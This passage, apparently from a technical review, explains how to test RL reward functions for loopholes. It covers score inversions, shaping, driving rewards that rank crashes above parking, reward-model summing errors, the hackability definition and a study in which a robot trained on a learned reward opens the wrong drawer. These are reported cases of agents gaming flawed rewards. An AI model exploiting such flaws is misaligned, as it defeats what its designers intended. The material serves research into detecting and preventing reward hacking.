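Suppose Φ is minus the distance to the destination in metres, there is no discounting, and the reward function subtracts 5 for following another car too closely. The tester compares ten seconds of tailgating with ten seconds at a safe distance. Without shaping, the margin is −5. The tailgating car ends 8 metres closer to the destination, so shaping changes the margin to +3, a false inversion. If both cars drive on to the destination, the 8-point difference from shaping disappears.

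The error can also go the other way and hide an inversion. If the circling car is 20 metres from the goal when the record stops, this shaping reward turns its margin of +4 into −16. If it stayed about that far away, it would have to circle until step 208 before the inversion showed again. The tester can avoid both errors by continuing the runs to a common end state or subtracting the end terms. The designer can help by keeping shaping separate from the true reward, as Knox recommends, so that the tester can calculate both returns.

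Many rewards for progress look like potential-based shaping but leave out the discount factor γ. *Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains an agent to edit summaries of the shape of data, considers rewarding each edit by how much it improves the objective. With discounting, a gain and a later loss of the same size don't cancel exactly. For example, suppose a car earns 1 for each metre forward and loses 1 for each metre back. At γ = 0.99, driving a metre forward and then a metre back returns the car to where it started but earns 1 − 0.99 = 0.01.

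### Calculating by hand: nine driving rewards

A written reward formula and a few facts about the task are enough to estimate returns without any record. Knox and colleagues used this method to compare the return of the crash with that of the parked car. They chose ten of the 19 publications in their review to characterise in full. Only one of the ten completely described its reward function, discount factor, ending rule and step length, so Knox and colleagues got the missing details by writing to the researchers. A collision appears to be impossible in one of the ten tasks, which left nine for the comparison.

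For each reward function, they estimated the return for staying parked, for arriving, and for driving well until a crash halfway to the destination. They assumed that the car avoided all avoidable penalties and earned the best available rewards until any crash, rather than specifying every state and action. They took the route to be 1 km long if nothing indicated its length, and they applied no discount.

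One of the nine rewards is for driving through a roundabout. For every tenth of a second, the car receives its speed in metres per second, up to a limit, minus 0.1. A collision costs 10 and leaving the lane costs 1. Half of the 125-metre route takes 12.5 seconds at 5 metres per second, which is 125 steps:

crash: 125 × 5 − 125 × 0.1 − 10 − 1 = 601.5

The parked car receives a reward of −0.1 at each of the 500 steps before time runs out, for a return of −50. The car collects enough reward in about a fifth of a second to offset the collision penalty.

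| Task | Route (km) | Crash halfway | Parked | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through a crowd | 0.04 | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |
| Crossing an intersection | 0.02 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Roundabout | 0.125 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town, reward from the paper that introduced the CARLA simulator | 1 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town, learning that starts from human driving | 1 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
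| Town, choosing manoeuvres for a motion planner | 1 | 174.8 | −3,711 | 549.6 |
| Town, with target speeds | 1 | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Motorway with overtaking | 1 | 667 | 0 | 1,354 |
| Racing video game | 9.87 | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |

Only the first two functions give the parked car the higher return. In the other seven, the collision penalty is usually tiny compared with the rewards for speed or progress. In the CARLA paper's reward, a metre of progress adds 1 and total collision damage subtracts 0.00002. The racing reward has no collision penalty, but Knox and colleagues caution that a game shouldn't be held to the safety standards of real roads.

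Hand calculation is prone to error. For the crash in the crowd, Knox and colleagues report a return of −515.71, but the reward formula gives about −2,342, and only that value is consistent with their later calculation. Their reported returns for the motorway, 673.9 and 1,357.9, are also slightly higher than the sums of their terms. The table uses the recalculated values, and neither correction changes the order of the returns.

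The assumptions matter more than the slips. Assuming flawless driving before the crash raises the crash return, which makes an inversion more likely. But most of the gaps between the two returns are hundreds of points, so ordinary driving imperfections wouldn't close them. For the motorway, the researcher didn't know how long a time step lasted, so Knox and colleagues assumed 30 steps per second. At one step per second, the crash would still return about 15, compared with 0 for not setting out.

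The town reward with target speeds is more sensitive. A parked car earns 0.25 per step because its speed isn't infinitely far from the target, and Knox and colleagues assume that the simulator ends the run after ten seconds without movement. If the car could sit still for four minutes, it would earn more than it does by crashing. The ordering therefore depends on this assumption, which is fair because the task's own rules end a run when the car stops for no reason. Knox and colleagues encourage readers to try other assumptions and expect the overall results to hold.

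### How much risk a reward function accepts

To measure how much reckless driving a reward function tolerates, Knox and colleagues use all three returns. They look for the probability of arriving, p, at which the reward function is indifferent between parking and setting out:

G(parked) = p · G(arrival) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

Solving for p gives:

p = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(arrival) − G(crash)]

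For the intersection, p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835. Any policy that crosses safely more often than that has a higher expected return than staying put, including one that crashes on 16 percent of its attempts.

They then convert p into a distance. For every crash there are p/(1 − p) successful trips, and the crash itself happens half a route from the start:

km per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

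This gives 0.11 km for the intersection and 1.02 km for the crowd. The other seven functions rank a guaranteed crash above parking, so no crash rate is high enough to reverse the ranking.

Knox and colleagues estimated how far American drivers travel per collision reported to the police. They then took the worst age group, 16- and 17-year-olds, and multiplied its crash risk by 37, a figure from research on blood alcohol and crashes, to estimate the rate for drunk drivers of that age. Even the most cautious of the nine reward functions, designed for driving in a crowd, would favour a policy that crashes about 2,000 times as often as those drunk teenagers over not driving at all. Knox and colleagues call the human figures very rough bounds on what American society tolerates, but the comparison would hold even if they were wrong by a large factor.

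Multiplying the 1.02 km by the factor of 2,000 gives about one crash every 2,000 km for the drunk teenagers, or one in 100,000 crossings of the 20-metre intersection. According to the formula, the intersection reward would need a crash return of about −180,000, instead of −10.1, to set even that standard.

One objection is that such a penalty would stop the agent from learning. A beginner crashes often, so it would correctly conclude that it should never move and would never get the practice it needs. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a reasonably good policy, or begin with a small collision penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. In the second case, the early penalty is temporary shaping, so the test should use the final one.

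### Averaging simulated runs with shared seeds

If chance affects what happens after the correction, one run of each version isn't enough to estimate an expected return. The tester simulates both versions many times and averages the differences. Using the same random inputs for both members of a pair makes the average more precise. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, give the variance for M pairs:

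Var(mean difference) = [Var(G_A) + Var(G_B) − 2 Cov(G_A, G_B)] / M

Suppose each return has a standard deviation of 5. With independent runs, the variance is 50/M. If shared seeds give a correlation of 0.9, the covariance is 22.5 and the variance falls to 5/M, so 20 pairs are as informative as 200 independent ones. The gain depends entirely on that correlation. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025), which tests the idea in an economic simulation, finds that pairing is no better than independent runs when the outcomes are uncorrelated. According to the formula, pairing would be worse than independent runs if the correlation were negative.

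An edit that adds a random draw still stops the two runs from using the same random numbers for the same events. Buffalo and colleagues illustrate this with a placebo vaccine in a simulated epidemic. The vaccine has no effect, but the program draws a random number for each vaccinated person to check whether it worked. Infections and recoveries then receive different numbers than in the run without the vaccine. Even with separate streams, this shift can occur within a stream.

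Their remedy is to calculate each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "car 12 brakes at step 40", so that the event gets the same number in both versions, whatever happened before it. Their placebo suggests a check for reward tests, which is to make an edit that changes only the number of random draws and see whether the return changes. A change means the program isn't matching the events properly, though there may still be mismatches elsewhere if the return stays the same.

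Small corrections help here too. In *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024), paired simulations of childbirth matched more closely when a treatment to prevent dangerous bleeding reached 10 percent of mothers than when it reached 90 percent. Matching by event also gave higher correlations than sharing one central random generator.

Differences in luck between the two versions don't bias the average difference in return, since each version still samples its own outcomes correctly, but they do mean the tester needs more runs. In a single pair of runs, luck can account for the entire difference. Even a precise average doesn't show whether the undesirable version usually earns more or just occasionally gets lucky.

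### Estimating the rest of a cut-off run

Some runs are too long to simulate to the end. The tester can add up the rewards so far and let a neural network estimate the rest. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, use an estimator of this kind:

Ĝₙ(τ) = Σ γᵗ R̂(sₜ, aₜ) + γⁿ Q̂(sₙ, aₙ)

The sum covers the first n steps, and R̂ is a learned model of the reward. Q̂ estimates the action value, the expected return from taking action aₙ in state sₙ and then following the policy.

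Their method decides whether an agent should learn from a new experience. It trains two copies of the agent for a short time, one with the experience and one without, and scores the behaviour of both with the same estimator. If including the experience lowers the score, the method discards it. Opryshko and colleagues prove that, when the simulated steps are accurate, the error of the estimated average return is at most:

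[(1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ)] · ε_R + γⁿ · ε_Q

Here ε_R and ε_Q are the largest errors of the reward model and the action values, both measured against the intended reward. A tester wants to know what reward the suspect function assigns, so the errors must be measured against that function instead. If its code is available, ε_R is zero and only the second term is left. At γ = 0.99, 37 percent of the action-value error remains after 100 steps and 5 percent after 300, so simulating for longer is the simplest way to improve the estimate.

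Without a discount, the full error in the network's estimate carries into the return. Suppose the tester stops the circling car at step 60, when it has 9 points, and the next 40 steps would bring another 6. If the network's estimate for those steps is above 2, the total exceeds the corrected drive's 11 and the tester finds the inversion, but if it is below 2, the tester misses it. Opryshko and colleagues point out that errors partly cancel when the same networks score both versions from the same starting states. Here the corrected drive has already ended and needs no estimate, so it has no error to offset the one in the circling car's return.

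The network's training data matter just as much. Opryshko and colleagues deliberately train their estimator on experience without reward hacking. In one of their small environments, the agent should push a box upwards, but a faulty cell gives 5 points each time the agent steps on it. Their estimator scores this exploit lower than the intended behaviour, although the actual reward function rewards it more. This protects the agent, but a tester who used the estimator would wrongly conclude that the reward function was sound. A test of a reward function needs a value estimate based on that function's own rewards, including those for the unwanted behaviour.

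Learned values can also drift far from the true returns. When Opryshko and colleagues removed their safeguard and froze the reward model, the predicted return for one simulated four-legged robot was far above anything it could achieve, while its true performance collapsed. A simple check against the highest possible return catches errors this large. The circling car can pass at most ten waypoints in 40 steps, so any estimate above 10 for continued circling must be wrong.

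### Summing a reward model's scores

Reward models learn from people's choices between short clips of behaviour. The usual method assumes that people add up the rewards within each clip, and that the probability of choosing clip h over clip h′ is:

σ(Σ r in h − Σ r in h′)

The function σ turns a difference into a probability. People also think about what will happen after the clip ends. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses a model of choice in which people judge each clip by its rewards plus the value of its last state, meaning the future reward they expect from there.

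Marklund and colleagues prove that when the usual method learns from such choices, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. This holds if every comparison shows two single steps from the same state, the comparisons link all the states, and there is unlimited data. Both clips in a comparison start with the same reward, so people choose according to the value of the state that each step leads to, and the method fits this value as if it were the reward. With longer clips, the learned reward becomes a mixture of reward and value.

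Adding up such scores counts the same future reward more than once. For example, suppose the only reward in a maze is 10 points for reaching the exit. People expect an agent at the last door to get out, so the model gives the door a score of 9 and the exit a score of 10. An agent that walks through the door and leaves collects 19, while one that stands at the door for five steps collects 45 without leaving the maze.

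In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent must climb a ladder to get a key. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that trained on a learned reward and stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Reaching the top was a step towards getting the key, but the reward model rewarded it as an end in itself.

Even a small share of value in the learned reward can lead an agent to behave badly. Marklund and colleagues construct a world with three states: a common state with a reward of 0, an intermediate state with a reward of −1, and a goal with a large reward M. After reaching the goal, the agent spends a long time back in the common state. If the learned reward for the intermediate state is M/20, the agent maximises its learned reward by staying there forever, and its true average reward is −1, the worst possible.

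If training adds up the scores in the maze, the 45 points are the return that the learner is trained to maximise, and the inversion is a fault. If the designers only use the model to compare the final states of finished runs, the sum has no meaning, and the tester should compare those final scores instead.

People's feedback sometimes expresses how good an action is compared with the best one available, which is called its advantage. Summing advantages is less harmful. If the environment isn't random, the optimal advantage of a step is r + γV(s′) − V(s), where V is the value function. This is the true reward plus potential-based shaping with V as the potential, so over a whole run the shaping terms cancel except at the start and end. But the cancellation requires exact advantages, and Marklund and colleagues cite experiments in which agents performed poorly when the learned reward only approximated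 them.

The constant in the proof is also a problem when the two runs differ in length, because it changes the margin between them. If both clips in every human comparison have the same length, adding a constant to all rewards changes both sums equally, so people's choices can't determine it. In the circling example, an extra 0.1 per step adds 7 points to the margin, and there is no way to tell from the human data whether those points belong there. Training fixes the constant at some value, often by shifting the scores to a convenient average, so the tester should use the scores after that shift.

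## What it means when the worse behaviour scores higher

A score inversion points to a loophole if four premises hold:

- People prefer the corrected version.
- The agent could have produced it.
- Both returns are right.
- The two versions differ only in the behaviour at issue.

If people prefer the corrected version and the returns are correct, the reward function ranks this pair wrongly. That is a flaw whether or not the other two premises hold, but those premises connect it to the agent's behaviour. If the agent had no better option, fixing the reward function may not change what it does. If the versions also differ in some other way, the reward for that difference may have caused the wrong ranking.

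| Premise | How it can be false | Check |
|---|---|---|
| People prefer the correction | The tester removes a detour that kept the car away from a school at closing time | Ask people who had no part in the edit |
| The agent could have produced it | The corrected car brakes for a pedestrian whom a parked van hid from its sensors | Let someone who sees only the sensor data attempt the correction |
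| Both returns are right | The replay leaves out a penalty that applied during training | Replay the original run and compare it with the logged rewards |
| Nothing else differs | The corrected car also takes a shorter route | Compare the two runs attribute by attribute |

Testers can easily forget that the pedestrian is hidden from the car, because they usually see more than the agent does. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), a theoretical paper on when rewards can express goals, allows for a designer who observes more than the agent. A car can't brake for a pedestrian it doesn't detect, but it can slow down at every parked van. A fair test therefore compares slowing at every van with slowing at none, averaged over vans with and without someone behind them.

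### Is the reward at fault, or the training?

Ng's guide *Machine Learning Yearning* (2018) describes a closely related check, the optimization verification test. It applies to any program that searches for the output with the highest score. His first example is a speech recogniser that transcribes "I love machine learning" as "I love robots". The program can't score every possible sentence, so it follows up only the most promising candidates. To find the cause of the error, Ng scores both sentences. If the correct one scores higher, the search missed it. Otherwise the scoring is wrong.

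Another of his examples is a helicopter that learns to land with its engine off. A crash might earn −1,000, and a safe landing a positive reward that depends on how smooth it was. After training, the helicopter's landings are bumpier and look less safe than a human pilot's. Ng compares the reward R for the two trajectories:

- R(human) > R(helicopter): the reward function ranks them correctly, but the learning algorithm found the worse landing. Work on the algorithm.
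- R(human) ≤ R(helicopter): the reward function fails to favour the better landing. Work on the reward.

The pilot's landing only has to be better than the helicopter's, not the best possible. The engineer can use the result to decide whether to work first on the reward function or the learning algorithm, but it doesn't rule out a fault in the other. A reward function that ranks one pair correctly may be wrong elsewhere, and when the reward function is wrong, the learning algorithm may be weak too.

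A human's run and a minimal correction can give opposite answers. Suppose that a safe landing earns 20 points, minus 2 for each unit of bumpiness and 1 for each metre from the target:

| Landing | Bumpiness | Metres off | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helicopter | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| Human pilot | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Helicopter's landing, edited to be soft | 1 | 1 | 17 |

If people prefer the pilot's landing, the reward function puts too much weight on accuracy. But the edited landing scores higher than the original, so a tester who compared only those two would blame the learning algorithm. The tester would be right if the helicopter can land both softly and accurately, because training then missed a landing that scores 17 points. If a soft landing without an engine always involves some drift, the edited landing is impossible and its score is irrelevant.

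We know the pilot's run is possible because somebody flew it, although a pilot may see things that the helicopter's sensors miss. However, it probably differs from the helicopter's run throughout, which makes it harder to tell what caused an inversion. A minimally corrected run isolates the cause but needs a separate check that it is possible. Where a good human run exists, it makes sense to score it along with the helicopter's run and the corrected one.

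### A reckless drive that ends well

When outcomes depend on chance, one pair of trajectories can mislead even if both returns are exact. Suppose a car earns 10 for arriving and loses 1 per minute, and a drive with a crash returns −1,000 in total. The car overtakes on a blind bend, meets nobody and arrives after 5 minutes, for a return of 5. In the corrected version, it waits behind the slower vehicle and arrives after 7 minutes, for a return of 3. But overtaking there causes a crash 1 time in 100 and waiting never does, so the expected return is about −5 for overtaking and 3 for waiting.

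| Choice | Return if it ends well | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Overtake | 5 | 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −5.05 |
| Wait | 3 | 3 |

The margin for the two drives is +2, but the reward function is not at fault. The road was empty, so arriving two minutes earlier was the better outcome. People object to the overtaking because of what could have happened, and the expected returns account for this, with a margin of −8.05. Muslimani and colleagues therefore rank probability distributions over trajectories by expected return when a task involves chance.

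To estimate expected returns, the tester has to draw new traffic many times from the branching point onwards and use each draw for both versions. Replaying the original traffic in both versions isn't enough, because if the road was empty in the original, it is also empty in the corrected version, and overtaking scores higher again. Inferring the traffic from the record isn't enough either, because that keeps only traffic in which the overtaking ended safely.

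A simulation can still miss rare accidents. In 100 simulated attempts at this overtaking manoeuvre, there is a 37 percent chance of seeing no crash, and the average margin would then be +2. It is safer to estimate the crash probability separately and put it into the formula. Here the two choices have equal expected returns at about one crash in 500 attempts. If the real risk is one in 1,000, overtaking has the higher expected return. If people still find that risk unacceptable, the inversion is genuine.

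Comparing more single runs wouldn't necessarily reveal such a fault. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two actions. The safe one always earns 0, and the risky one either wins some amount or loses 10, with equal probability. If a win earns 11, the risky action averages 0.5 and is the better choice, but if a win earns 9, it averages −0.5 and the safe action is better. Both reward functions rank winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing. A tester who compares only outcomes therefore can't tell them apart, although they lead a learner to opposite decisions.

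### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

Someone who objects to the lucky overtaking is judging the decision and not its result. Knox and colleagues propose that people usually compare short clips of behaviour in this way, and they measure the quality of the decisions by regret:

regret(τ) = Σ [V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ)]

V\*(s) is the highest expected return available from state s, and Q\*(s, a) is the expected return of taking action a there and acting optimally afterwards. Each term is the expected return lost by taking a instead of an optimal action. Overtaking on the bend has a regret of 3 − (−5.05) = 8.05 whatever the outcome, and waiting has a regret of 0.

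Regret and summed reward can disagree even when nothing is random. In a grid where each step has a reward of −1, a clip of two good moves and a clip of two bad moves both have a return of −2. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives the bad clip a regret of 4, because each bad move wastes a step and makes another one necessary. In another example from Knox and colleagues, one clip ends just before a speeding car hits a brick wall, while the other shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. Only the scrape has reduced the reward so far, so the clip of the car about to crash has the higher sum.

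To find out which account fits people better, Knox and colleagues taught volunteers the rules and rewards of a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50, hitting a sheep cost 50, and the road surfaces, coins and roadblocks had small values. They then collected 1,812 judgements of pairs of clips from 50 people. They measured each account's prediction error by cross-entropy, where lower is better:

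| Account of people's choices | Error |
|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.69 |
| Summed reward | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

Regret predicted the choices better, but neither account came close to predicting them all. The game also involved no chance, so the experiment doesn't show how people judge a reckless decision that turns out well.

For a test of a reward function, the disagreement matters mainly when the tester shows people unfinished runs. Without chance or discounting, the terms in the regret formula cancel to:

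regret(τ) = V\*(s₀) − [G(τ) + V\*(s_end)]

Both versions start in the same state, so V\*(s₀) is the same for both. If both also continue until the task is over, no reward remains and V\*(s_end) is 0, so the version with the higher return has the lower regret. When outcomes involve chance, this holds on average, because a policy's expected regret over complete runs is V\*(s₀) minus its expected return, J(π). Comparing expected returns therefore also compares the quality of decisions, without having to solve the task first to calculate V\*.

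*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) introduced the model of choice from the previous section, in which people also count the reward they expect after the clip. They may not expect optimal behaviour. Two people could want the same thing from a car but disagree about the clip at the brick wall because only one of them expects the car to brake in time. Showing complete runs removes this source of disagreement too.

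The wording of the question might also affect whether people judge decisions or outcomes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this with nine people per group in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved judgements slightly but significantly towards summed reward. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect. They then added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place and tested ten people per group. One question meant to draw attention to where the vehicle ended up instead moved judgements significantly towards regret.

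The groups were small and the effects mixed, so a tester shouldn't rely on wording alone. To compare two finished runs, the tester should ask people which one they would rather have happen. To compare expected returns, the tester should describe both options with their odds, such as arriving two minutes earlier with a 1 in 100 chance of a crash, and ask which one the car should choose.

### From two runs to two policies

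Training chooses between policies, and Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define the problem at that level. They call two reward functions hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two reward functions. If one is the true reward and the other is a proxy that scores the worse behaviour higher, a learner could raise its proxy return by moving to a policy that is worse under the true reward.

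In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because cleaning the attic earns 1 and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, even though the owner values the second result twice as much. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is not hackable if the robot picks a set of rooms to clean, because cleaning one room never scores higher than cleaning two.

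A score inversion has the same form as hacking, but it compares trajectories instead of policies and uses people's judgement instead of the true reward. If nothing is random, the inversion is a case of hacking as long as the set of policies includes one that reproduces the worse trajectory and one that reproduces the corrected trajectory. In the grid world, the agent that steps back visits the same cell twice, moving back the first time and forward the second. A policy that depends only on the current cell can't do this reliably, so the agent needs a memory or a clock. If there is randomness, each policy can produce many trajectories, and only an inversion of the expected returns meets the definition.

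Hackability is very common. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every policy is allowed, including those that choose actions at random, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same value. The reason is easiest to see for an agent that can choose a policy by flipping a weighted coin at the start and then stick to it.

If no policy is best under both rewards, the best policy under the proxy and the best policy under the true reward form a hackable pair. The same is true of the two worst policies if no policy is worst under both. A hackable pair can also exist when the rewards share a best and a worst policy. For example, a third policy might score the same under the proxy as a 60 percent chance of the best policy and a 40 percent chance of the worst, but only the same under the true reward as a 40 percent chance of the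 best and a 60 percent chance of the worst. An even chance of each would then score higher than the third policy under the true reward but lower under the proxy. Only complete agreement between the two rewards rules out such cases.

We should therefore expect an imperfect reward function to rank some pair of policies wrongly. An inversion is informative because it identifies a particular pair, often one that includes behaviour an agent has already shown. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" because it counts complicated good behaviour that the proxy undervalues, even if no learner would come across it. Their example is solving climate change, which a robot is very unlikely to do while learning to wash dishes. They also stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking in practice.

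### How serious the flaw is

The size of the margin doesn't measure how serious the flaw is. Multiplying every reward by 100 turns a margin of 4 into 400 without changing which policies are best. A learner that optimises thoroughly may also adopt the worse behaviour because of a tiny margin. If people hardly care which version happens, even a large margin may be harmless.

Skalse and colleagues suggest counting a wrongly ranked pair only if the true values differ by more than a threshold ε. A tester without a true reward can ask people how strongly they prefer the correction, or express the flaw as how much risk the reward function allows, as with the crash rates in the driving rewards. It also matters whether the agent can repeat the behaviour, as with the step back in the grid world.

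### Finding the term that caused it

Many hand-written reward functions are weighted sums, which makes it possible to divide the margin among their terms. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, describe each trajectory by a list of measured outcomes x₁, …, xₙ, such as trip time and cost, with a weight wᵢ for each. For an undesirable version A and its correction B:

margin = Σ wᵢ · [xᵢ(A) − xᵢ(B)]

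The circling car from the previous section had a margin of +4. Its three terms contribute as follows:

| Term | Weight | Circling | Corrected | Contribution to the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoints passed | 1 | 25 | 4 | +21 |
| Goal reached | 10 | 0 | 1 | −10 |
| Steps taken | −0.1 | 100 | 30 | −7 |

The reward for waypoints causes the inversion, and the other two terms work against it. The same numbers show which weights would rank this pair correctly. If w is the reward per waypoint, g the reward for the goal and c the cost per step, the corrected drive scores higher when:

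21w < g + 70c

Shi and Knox use constraints of this form to find weights that agree with people's preferences. Each judgement rules out part of the remaining range of weights, and they construct the next pair so that the answer will rule out as much as possible.

Satisfying one inequality doesn't close the loophole, however. With g and c unchanged, lowering w to 0.8 gives a margin of −0.2, so the pair passes. But the circling car still gains 0.1 per step on average, and after 104 steps it outscores the corrected version again. Circling loses reward on average only when w falls below 0.4, where the waypoint rewards no longer offset the step penalties. Rewarding each waypoint only once would be a more direct repair, because the car would earn nothing more by returning to it.

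Overlapping terms make the breakdown harder to read. In their work on driving rewards, Knox and colleagues give the example of separate penalties for collisions and for repair costs. Both count the damage to the car, so a tester who looks at each term separately may underestimate how much the reward function penalises a crash. If a reward function multiplies its terms or uses a neural network, the tester can't simply divide the return into terms. The tester can still replace one input at a time with its value from the other version and recalculate the return, but the result may depend on the order of the replacements.

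### Ties and missing attributes

A margin of zero means that the reward function gives a learner no reason to prefer either version, so its choice depends on chance or on which version it finds first. Ng counts a tie against the reward function because the better behaviour should score strictly higher. But under Skalse and colleagues' definition, a tie doesn't make two rewards hackable, because the learner gains nothing from the worse behaviour.

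The most likely cause is a missing attribute. If a driving reward covers progress but not passenger comfort, a smooth drive and a jerky one that take the same time get the same reward. When the reward is a weighted sum, the designer can check for this by comparing the measured outcomes. If they are all equal in the two versions, no choice of weights can give the versions different scores, and the designer has to add a new measurement. If some outcomes differ, either their weights are zero or their contributions cancel, and changing the weights can break the tie. Clipping can also produce a tie by cutting two different rewards to the same limit.

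A small change to the reward function can break an exact tie. The cleaning robot that does only the attic earns 1 from the attic-only proxy, and it still earns 1 after the smallest correction, which is to clean the other two rooms too. If the designer adds a penalty of 0.1 per room for electricity, the robot earns 0.9 for the attic and 0.7 for the whole house, so the tie becomes an inversion. The breakdown then shows electricity as the only term that favours the worse behaviour, but reducing its weight would be the wrong repair, because the other two rooms earn nothing and any penalty above zero would still make cleaning them lower the score.

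The same thing happens with the jerky drive. Hard acceleration usually saves a little time, so without a comfort term the jerky drive will often score slightly higher, and the reward for speed will appear to be the cause. Before changing the weight of the term that favours the bad version, a tester should therefore ask why people dislike that version and whether any term measures what they dislike. Comfort is hard to measure directly, so Shi and Knox suggest a substitute such as passengers' satisfaction ratings.

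## When unwanted behaviour grows without a score inversion

Training can make an unwanted behaviour more common even if the reward function scores the corrected version higher. The margin compares the bad run with only one better run, but at the start of training a policy may mostly produce other kinds of runs that score far below both. Training replaces these with higher-scoring runs, which can include the unwanted behaviour. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports this in robots that learn from a reward calculated from camera images.

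### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

In Luo and colleagues' main task, a simulated robot arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer is already partly open. A run is labelled a wrong-object failure if the robot fails the task but pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further open. The labels are based on the simulator's record of the drawers' positions, so they don't depend on the reward.

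The reward comes from Robometer, a reward model that takes video frames and a written instruction. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (*Robometer*, 2026) trained it on over a million recordings of robots and people to estimate how far a task has progressed and whether it is complete. Luo and colleagues gave it eight frames from each run and used its probability of success at the last frame as the return. They repeated the experiment with RoboReward-8B, a model from *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) that rates a whole run from 1 to 5.

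The robot's policy had already learned from demonstrations when Luo and colleagues trained it with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, for 40 rounds of 126 attempts. They tested it before and after this training on the same 512 random seeds. As a control, they trained the same starting policy with a reward based on how far the middle drawer actually opened. Before training, 17.2 percent of runs succeeded and 14.1 percent were wrong-object failures. The table shows how these rates changed after training, in percentage points.

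| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

With Robometer as the reward, wrong-object failures rose from 14 to 25 percent, increasing in all five training runs. The change was small and within the margin of error when the reward was true completion. The task, starting policy and algorithm were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the reward.

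Luo and colleagues also trained a second starting policy with Robometer and compared each test run before and after training. Of the runs that had first failed in some way other than acting on the wrong object, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures. Most of the new wrong-object failures therefore replaced runs in which the robot had achieved very little.

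### A near tie, far above the average

Before training, Robometer gave the first policy's runs these average scores:

- wrong-object failures: 0.61
- successes: 0.64
- all runs: 0.32

On average, opening the wrong drawer scores 0.03 lower than opening the right one, so there is no inversion. This isn't quite the corrected-pair test, because Luo and colleagues compared groups of runs and didn't edit individual ones. A randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen wrong-drawer run only about 54 percent of the time. A tester with many pairs would probably have found inversions in some of them, but the average would have passed.

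Two more common checks also passed. The success rate rose during training, and Robometer separated successes from failures well. If we pick one success and one failure at random, the success scores higher about 85 percent of the time. But only 72 of the 424 failures, or 17 percent, involved the wrong drawer, and the others were easy to tell from successes:

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.85

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy estimates can mislead if they come from outputs unlike those of the policy being trained. Here the runs came from that policy, and the overall accuracy figure still did not reveal the problem.

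In three simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on held-out runs and the performance of policies trained with it. The drawer results are compatible with this, since success rose there too, but a success rate doesn't show what kinds of failures remain.

To find the cause, Luo and colleagues rescored stored runs with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", all scores fell to nearly zero. With "open the top drawer", runs that opened the middle drawer still averaged 0.75, and those that opened the top one averaged 0.60. Robometer's score depends on the kind of task but hardly on which drawer the instruction names. Liang and colleagues did include videos paired with the wrong instruction in its training, but took these from different tasks. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples of the same action on another object in the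 same scene.

### Why behaviour with an above-average score grows

Many training methods reward a policy for a high return but charge it for moving away from the initial policy π₀. They maximise:

E[r(τ)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r(τ) is the return of a trajectory τ. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the new distribution over trajectories differs from the old one. The number β controls how strongly that difference is penalised, so a large β means weak optimisation.

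The best policy has a simple form, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves for whole trajectories. Define a distribution π\* that multiplies each trajectory's old probability by a factor that grows with its return:

π\*(τ) = π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for r and substituting it into the objective gives:

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only if π = π\*. The best policy is therefore π\*.

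To see what happens to one kind of outcome c, add up the new probabilities of all its trajectories:

new share of c = old share of c × (mean of exp(r/β) in c) / (mean of exp(r/β) in all runs)

When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the formula becomes:

new share of c ≈ old share of c × [1 + (mean r in c − mean r in all runs) / β]

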